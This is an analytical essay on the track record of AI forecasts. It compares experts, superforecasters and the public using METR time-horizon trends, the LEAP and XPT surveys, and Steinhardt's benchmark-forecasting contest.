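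Experts' forecasts of energy costs have erred in both directions. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts have tended to overestimate the future cost of renewable energy. Meng and colleagues (2021) found that simple trend models forecast energy costs more accurately overall than experts did, although both usually underestimated progress. Wiser and colleagues (2021) surveyed wind-power experts after costs had fallen much faster than respondents to an earlier survey had predicted, and found that experts now expected far lower costs in future.

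These studies support taking AI trends seriously when experts expect a slowdown. But the cost of electricity is easy to track because a kilowatt-hour is the same product every year. Farmer and Lafond contrast it with television sets, which have improved so much that their prices are hard to compare over time. AI is more like television sets, and researchers keep having to change how they measure it.

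### When tests become too easy

Most benchmark scores are percentages, so a straight line through them will eventually pass 100%. Even below that ceiling, it is hard to judge how fast scores will rise. Epoch AI checked the benchmark forecasts from the survey on AI progress in 2025. On Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity problems, the best score started at 35%. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. Some respondents had reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already 72%, some expected the usual rapid rise towards the ceiling. The median forecast there was 88%, but the best score reached only 81%.

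The time horizon has no such ceiling in principle, because researchers can always add longer tasks, though they can run out of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at the seven-month rate. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

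Long tasks are also expensive to time. When METR (2026) expanded its tests in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

Researchers can continue a trend after a test stops being useful by linking that test to newer ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to put many benchmarks on one scale. If several AI models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is. The combined scale is good for ranking models, but it is less clear that ten points near the top represent as much progress as ten points near the bottom, which matters when extrapolating the trend.

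Another problem is that a model may do well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks with new questions every month and tests that developers can't see.

Cotra doubts that adding longer tasks would keep the time horizon useful as a measure for long. A month-long project is easier to divide among several people than a single bug fix. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others did the parts, and together they could keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. But to the extent it works, a modest rise in the measured horizon could mean a very large rise in what AI can do.

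### Test scores and real work

Even an accurate trend can be based on the wrong tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Labs often train models by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest on this kind of task. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

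In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new METR tests that included tasks requiring judgment. For one task, models had to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for employees.

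METR's defence is that time horizons differ between kinds of work but grow in a similar way. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though often with less reliable data. The horizons varied widely, but the trends were again roughly exponential. If growth is generally similar, a forecaster can use the growth rate from software and needs only a separate starting point for each kind of work.

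Naam challenges this defence with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models, the 80% horizons he derives from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A different starting point could explain that gap, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which would mean the growth rates differ too.

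Four months is a short time from which to judge a trend. The internal horizon could also stay low for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. For example, if a quarter of the jobs that employees give to AI are impossible or too vague, no model can succeed at 80% of them. Even so, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tests can do a day's work in an office.

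AI's usefulness doesn't always lag behind its test scores. Respondents to the 2025 survey predicted most benchmark scores well, but they expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but according to Epoch AI, tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Customers' willingness to pay grew faster than almost anyone expected, including people who already thought AI was progressing quickly.

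### When the pace changes

Progress could slow because companies can't keep increasing computing power and spending at the same rate. METR's data would give little warning of this, because the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like steady exponential growth. Small differences in the data therefore lead to very different estimates of where the curve will level off.

Forecasters can at least calculate how much a slowdown would matter. If the doubling time rose from seven months to 14, the 80% horizon would take 34 months to grow from 1.5 hours to eight, reaching that length in February 2029. The experts' median of 2030 therefore implies an even sharper slowdown, at least from the starting point they had in April. Defenders of extrapolation can also forecast the inputs separately. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power fairly informative, because they follow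 from the economics of hardware and because companies must commit money to chips before using them. But the forecaster must then decide how much progress depends on each input, which requires some of the causal reasoning that extrapolation was supposed to avoid.

Expecting the pace to change can also make a forecast worse, and people who extended the recent trend did better in 2025. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, might bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. A commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

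On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the result would be below about 40. By 5 March, after seeing Opus 4.6, Cotra thought 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100.

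METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025 points to a similar break. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 1.3 to three times the earlier pace, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An old trend line would need only a small correction at the low end of that range, but at the high end, progress expected to take three years would take one year.

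In defense of extrapolation, a clear numerical forecast let Cotra spot the error within two months. Sarma and colleagues likewise want monitoring that detects sudden changes as well as extending trends. But quick correction helps much more with next year's forecast than with a distant one, because differences in doubling time compound. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in one year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of eight if it doubles every four. After three years, the factors are about 35 and 512.

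## How far the forecasts of experts and generalists differ

In LEAP's 2025 surveys, superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. In spring 2026, however, the superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. This result does not fit the argument that insiders expect progress too soon and generalists correct them.

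### How LEAP compares the groups

Each LEAP survey has five or six questions. Murphy and colleagues write that each question comes with background information, including past figures where these exist. On most numerical questions, participants give a middle estimate, a low one that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and the public $8, and adds prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

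Everyone answers the same questions, so differences in wording can't explain differences between the groups. But showing everyone the same past figures may make their forecasts more similar. The groups also differed in effort, with the median superforecaster spending 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

Murphy and colleagues measure the gap between two groups with a statistic called Cliff's δ, which pairs every expert with every superforecaster:

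δ = share of pairs where the expert's forecast is higher − share where the superforecaster's is higher

A δ of 0 means neither group tends to give higher forecasts, and a δ of 1 means every expert's forecast is higher than every superforecaster's. If δ is 0.37 and there are no ties, the expert's forecast is higher in 68.5% of pairs of one expert and one superforecaster. A Mann–Whitney test shows how easily chance could produce a gap that large.

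### Agreement and disagreement in 2025

Fourteen questions in the first three waves had answers that clearly indicated faster or slower AI progress. These questions produced 68 forecasts, counting each date and each low, middle or high estimate separately. Superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly on 47 of them (69%). Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 18 (26%) and more on three (4%). Overall, δ was 0.098, so a randomly chosen expert would expect more progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time.

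The table gives δ for two of the questions where the groups could have disagreed most. One was about the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide, and the other was about the share of sales of recently approved drugs that would come from drugs discovered with AI. A positive δ means that experts gave higher forecasts.

| Question and year | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate | Significant at 5%? |
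|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving trips, 2027 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.44 | Yes |
| Self-driving trips, 2030 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.32 | Yes |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2027 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | No |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2030 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | No |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.22 | Yes |

The three forecasts on which superforecasters expected more progress are all in the bottom row. Six of the 18 on which they expected less are about self-driving cars. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which questions the organisers chose, and a survey with more questions about self-driving cars would have made superforecasters look more sceptical.

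The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of trips by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. These forecasts imply similar growth rates. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, and would have to double about every 12 months to reach 20% or about every 15 months to reach 8%. In their explanations, experts with high forecasts noted that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, was more than doubling every year. Those with low forecasts recalled how often companies had overpromised, and doubted that success in Phoenix would carry over to Boston.

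The typical superforecaster expected AI's share of drug sales to reach 45% by 2040, while the typical expert expected 25%. But a quarter of the experts gave 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less, so the typical superforecaster's answer fell within the middle half of the experts' answers.

The public differed more from the experts. The median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on FrontierMath by 2030, compared with the median expert's 75%, and to assist with 10% of US working hours, compared with 18%. Across the 68 forecasts, the public expected less progress than experts on 71% and more on 21%, with no significant difference on 9%. The public's forecasts weren't always the lowest, though, as its median for self-driving trips was 12%, above the superforecasters' 8%.

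The contrast between 69% and 9% makes superforecasters look closer to the experts than they were, because LEAP has only 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. If two groups of m and n people held the same views, chance would keep δ within roughly this distance of zero 95% of the time:

1.96 × √((m + n + 1) ÷ 3mn)

With 339 experts, the limit is about 0.16 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public. A gap of 0.1 would usually count as a difference between experts and the public, but not between experts and superforecasters. The overall δ between experts and the public was 0.16, so the gap between experts and superforecasters was about 60% as large.

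### Differences among the experts

Murphy and colleagues found little sign that LEAP's industry employees expect faster progress than its economists, as they should if optimists choose to work in AI or if owning shares in AI companies distorts people's judgment. They compared all six pairs of the four expert groups on each of the 68 forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The comparisons overlap so much that the excess may also be due to chance.

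This is some evidence against a large bias among insiders, but the test is weak. With 76 people in each of two groups, δ must reach about 0.18 to be significant, so LEAP could easily have missed a gap as large as the one between experts and the public. Few of the industry employees worked at the leading companies, so the result provides little evidence about staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Individual experts disagreed a great deal, even though their professions didn't predict how. Murphy and colleagues split the total variation in experts' forecasts into two parts:

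total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' average forecasts

Disagreement between experts and the uncertainty of individual experts each accounted for about half of the total variance. For the share of working hours that AI would assist in 2030, the total standard deviation was 22 percentage points, and individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance. If the experts had agreed on their average forecasts but remained just as unsure, the standard deviation would still have been about 16 points.

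Individual uncertainty made up only 37% of the variation in the public's forecasts. Disagreement between people accounted for more of it, so members of the public were not necessarily more confident.

Superforecasters disagreed among themselves too. LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, asked for the best score AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems by 2030. The median expert expected 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. An individual superforecaster could easily have been more bullish than an individual expert.

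### Lab leaders and the median expert

The gap between LEAP's experts and the heads of the leading AI companies is much larger. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same month that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025.

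Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' dates for human-level or superhuman AI as 2026 to 2029, but they also quote a later forecast from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In August 2025 he expected something like AGI in five to ten years (about 2030 to 2035), perhaps at the lower end.

In LEAP's closest question in 2026, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median date was 2050, more than two decades after Amodei's.

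Some of that gap comes from the definition, under which a single occupation where AI falls short or costs too much is enough to delay the date. Amodei's "almost" allows for such exceptions.

The gap is easier to interpret for employment. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% from January 2025 to the end of 2030. Growth would have been 6.8% if the recent trend had continued, so the experts expected a marked slowdown, though they weren't asked how much of it they attributed to AI. Three quarters of them expected either growth or a fall of at most 4%.

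Murphy and colleagues also contrasted the leaders' claims with experts' forecasts of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Their paper originally reported that the average expert gave the scenario a 23% chance, but LEAP had never asked the experts how likely it was.

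### Forecasting what the panel will say

The question actually asked participants to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" best described AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%.

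The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through an example. Imagine an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. This expert trusts the panel to choose "rapid" as its most common answer 90% of the time if progress has been rapid, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it will do so even if progress has been slower. The probability that "rapid" comes out on top is then:

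0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

Predicting the share of votes takes a different calculation. Suppose the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects about 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Under the squared-error rule that LEAP uses for scoring, the expert's best answer is the weighted average, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. Under an absolute-error rule, the best answer would be the expert's median, 20%.

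| Question | This expert's best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

If LEAP's average expert had answered exactly as the question required, an answer of 23% would imply only about a 5% chance of rapid progress, under the same assumptions about the panel. The gap between experts and lab leaders would then be wider than the original paper suggested.

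Probably few people did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what participants were predicting. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread it. Since the organisers had mixed up the three versions, titotal thought many participants must have done so too. If so, nobody can tell what the 23% measures.

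The institute corrected the paper. *Introducing LEAP*, its summary of the first three waves, now also states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". The organisers defended the question itself, saying that people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. A vote gives them a result to score, and scoring is the main way to find out which forecasters to trust. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, added that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what their colleagues will say.

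titotal accepted that scoring matters but doubted that a single question could separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. One participant may answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not. Another may answer 50% because they think panellists choose more or less at random. titotal would ask directly for the probability of rapid progress, then ask about the panel separately. That seems the better design, because it lets researchers score the prediction about the panel and still find out what people believe about AI.

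The average member of the public answered 26% for "rapid", more than the experts' 23%, although the public expected less progress on most other questions. The wording may also explain this result. People with no idea how the panel will vote might put a third on each scenario, and some of those answers would raise a sceptical group's average for "rapid".

Bouchard also objected to the "slow" scenario, in which AI already does standard household and factory tasks and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless described this scenario as a plateau with few improvements in what AI can do. Anyone who expected less progress than the scenario describes had no lower option to choose, and the description may have made substantial progress seem like the minimum.

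Karger defended the paper by noting that several pieces of evidence support each of its five main findings, and titotal agreed that a flaw in one of 18 questions doesn't invalidate the rest. The comparisons of FrontierMath scores and self-driving trips, for example, don't depend on anyone's vote.

The AGI question from 2026 asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year this would happen if it did. The institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years, so participants had to imagine the opinions of a panel that may no longer exist by then. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, followed by a decade of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045.

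The date of 2050 also applies only if the panel agrees before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore 50% of 80%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance conditional on agreement before 2100 must reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' medians put that conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This calculation is approximate, because the medians come from different people's answers.

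### The shift among superforecasters in 2026

In LEAP's surveys in summer 2025 and spring 2026, participants forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver modeled on earthquake magnitudes. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest, includes the rise of humans. Participants divided 100% among the levels, and the institute calculated each person's average.

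| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages include only people who answered both times, so the shift can't have come from sceptics dropping out. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, and the superforecasters' average ended up almost the same as the experts' average nine months earlier. The superforecasters' most common choice for the likeliest level changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

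Individual forecasts changed more than the averages show, and in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The scale is roughly logarithmic, so going from level 8 to level 9 is a much bigger change in expected impact than going from 7 to 8.

Superforecasters may have raised their forecasts more because they update readily, as they did in the Good Judgment Project. They also started lower, so they had more room to move up. LEAP publishes its results, so some superforecasters may have seen the experts' forecasts and adjusted towards them. That adjustment can't be the whole explanation, because the experts also raised their forecasts rather than lowering them towards the superforecasters'.

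The superforecasters predicted earlier dates than the experts. Their median date for AGI was 2047, compared with the experts' 2050, though both groups gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did, even though their median forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours, almost the same as the experts'. Perhaps they gave more weight to the trend after 2026, or perhaps more of the experts expected it to break.

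The three-year difference in the AGI forecasts is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty and could disappear in the next survey. The median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a range of 26 years, again assuming that agreement comes before 2100.

Evidence from LEAP's other waves is mixed. At the end of 2025, experts still expected more progress than superforecasters where the two groups differed. Their forecasts for the total capacity of the largest data centres in 2030 were nearly the same, at 92 gigawatts for experts and 86 for superforecasters. In February 2026 the institute published forecasts of when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to calling the superforecasters "bullish" on this question, arguing that the full report was more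 nuanced than the institute's summary.

In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, participants answered questions about harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

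Superforecasters were at least as likely as experts to expect dramatic events, but people can expect more accidents without expecting faster progress. The tenth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth instead. The evidence that superforecasters now expect AI to advance sooner than experts do therefore comes mainly from two questions in one survey.

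### What capable AI would do to the economy

People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about its effects. In the spring survey, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. About two thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, but only half of the superforecasters did. Differences in when each group expects AGI can't easily explain that pattern.

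*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to separate these two kinds of disagreement. It covered 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy research, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants gave their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, which avoids LEAP's problem with predicted votes. They then forecast economic outcomes, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one had come true.

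A person's overall forecast should be roughly the average of their forecasts for the scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Two economists might agree that growth would be 4% after rapid progress and 2% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 40%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.8%. Two others might both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If one expects 3% growth after rapid progress and the other 10%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.6%, even though they agree on how likely rapid progress is.

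The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. Even in the moderate scenario, AI could do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. Yet the median forecast in every group was for the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, only modestly above the 2% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. To explain this, economists cited historical base rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and likely bottlenecks. Many of them therefore took the outside view of the economy while accepting fast progress in AI.

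Even when they assumed rapid progress, economists forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. At that rate an economy doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. In Hanson's growth transitions, it would double in weeks or months. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of wealth. Across the expert groups, about half of the forecast fall in participation was due to AI, or around 10 million lost jobs.

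These changes are large, but Karger and colleagues note that each has a historical parallel. For example, the US economy grew quickly after the Second World War, and fewer adults were in the labour force before women entered it in large numbers.

As in LEAP, forecasts varied more within each group than between groups. Economists' overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts for rapid progress varied much more. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. They attribute to Cunningham the contrasting view that economic forecasts differ mainly because people expect different rates of AI progress.

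Published research disagrees about effects in the same way. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because it can't yet reliably do many valuable tasks. At the other extreme, Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They expect AI to help produce new ideas and more AI, so that growth feeds on itself, but concede that regulation or physical limits could prevent this.

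However, the scenarios don't completely separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about economics. They describe AI in 2030, while many of the economic forecasts are for 2050. One economist may assume that AI stops improving soon after 2030, and another that it keeps improving for 20 years. Even if both accept the rapid scenario, they can have very different AI systems in mind when they forecast growth in 2050. Their disagreement would appear in the survey as one about economics, although much of it would be about AI.

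## Which group has predicted AI progress more accurately

Researchers can compare the accuracy of AI forecasters only on questions that have answers, and most of LEAP's questions run to 2030 or later. The most useful comparison so far comes from the XPT, whose participants forecast in 2022 what AI would be able to do by the middle of the decade.

### The XPT's four AI surprises

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. It combined a forecasting contest with a debate, and specialists and superforecasters gave probabilities and explained them to one another (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Participants went through four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved the accuracy of others' forecasts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). They could revise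 their answers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four AI outcomes: the Olympiad gold medal and scores on three benchmarks. MATH consists of math contest problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

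| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.30 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.47 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.16 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.74 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts did better on all four, though they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The gold medal was not a fluke. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that several AI systems got a perfect score at the next Olympiad, in July 2026.

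One way to compare the two records is to multiply the ratios:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

The four outcomes weren't independent, because language models improved much faster than most people expected, which raised all the scores. If the outcomes had been independent, someone who started with no preference between the two groups' forecasts should now favour the experts' by 65 to 1.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Two forecasters disagree only about the chance of a surge in language models, which one puts at 25% and the other at 10%. Both give each of the four outcomes an 80% chance if the surge comes and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Overall, the first forecaster therefore gives each outcome about a 24% chance and the second 12.5%, a ratio of 1.9. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the outcomes were independent, favours the first forecaster by 13 to 1. But it is almost impossible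 for all four outcomes to happen without a surge, so together they are evidence of little more than the surge itself. That favours the first forecaster by only 25 to 10, or 2.5 to 1.

The real outcomes were less closely linked than that. A model that does well on multiple-choice exams may still write poor proofs, so the Olympiad result probably adds some evidence. Even so, the evidence favours the experts by perhaps a few to one, far less than 65 to 1.

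### Knowledge or optimism

The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on two climate technologies, but this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

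The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on all six questions, and more accurate only where progress was fast. People who simply favour their own field would produce the same record. But the AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so a climate expert's mistake about hydrogen doesn't show that an AI expert was merely lucky. The superforecasters also expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

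The four outcomes in the table can't separate knowledge of AI from optimism, because AI beat expectations on every one. Tests on which AI did worse than expected would help, since someone who understands AI should be able to tell which tests it will soon pass, while an optimist will expect it to pass them all.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile.

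Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such algorithms do well on both. The median of all participants' forecasts did slightly better than the no-change algorithm, though the evidence for this is weak, and didn't beat the trend algorithm.

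These overall results are only weak evidence about AI in particular. Predicting no change works well when the question is whether somebody will use a nuclear weapon, but it would have done terribly on the MATH benchmark. The groups' similar overall accuracy is better evidence that neither has a general advantage than that they forecast AI equally well.

More XPT questions close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, the ratio of the two probabilities. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1. A group that gives low probabilities to dramatic events therefore needs many of them not to happen to make up for one that does.

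### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had released MATH, started an earlier contest in August 2021. He offered prizes for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions.

*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that forecasters had expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in the first year, but it reached 50.3%. They had expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. AI also did somewhat better than they expected at understanding videos, but somewhat worse on adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures robustness by testing whether a model can recognise images that someone has altered to fool it.

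The large first-year error on MATH came from a single result, the score of Google's Minerva model, which Google published on the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. They still misjudged the pace of progress, since they hadn't expected AI to pass 50% until 2025.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the error but can't explain all of it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. The score AI reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

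Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher himself, thought the typical researcher in the field would have done even worse. He had found the Hypermind forecasts for MATH surprisingly bold, although he was more bullish than most of his colleagues. Someone had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do. Researchers hadn't written down numerical forecasts, so nobody can check his guess.

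A commenter suggested that a base rate would have helped forecasters. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. One example chosen in hindsight isn't a reference class, but in 2021 forecasters could have collected the early history of many benchmarks and given large jumps more weight.

In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own numerical forecasts of the next year's MATH and MMLU results. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle of what he expected. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than him, while the Hypermind forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two already published methods would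 give 74.2%.

He had also written down where he thought progress on MATH would come from, so he could check his reasoning as well as his numbers. He identified most of the right sources, such as larger models, but forgot that developers would also train them on more data. He expected only some of the improvements he listed to happen, but most did. His inside view worked reasonably well over one year.

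Steinhardt then compared the two XPT groups. The XPT had asked about 2024 and later, so he had no results to score in 2023. Instead, he took each group's 95th percentile, the score it gave AI only a 5% chance of exceeding, and checked what chance Metaculus forecasters gave AI of exceeding it. These forecasters had seen an extra year of news.

| Benchmark in 2024 | Chance of exceeding superforecasters' 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding AI experts' 95th percentile |
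|---|---|---|
| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

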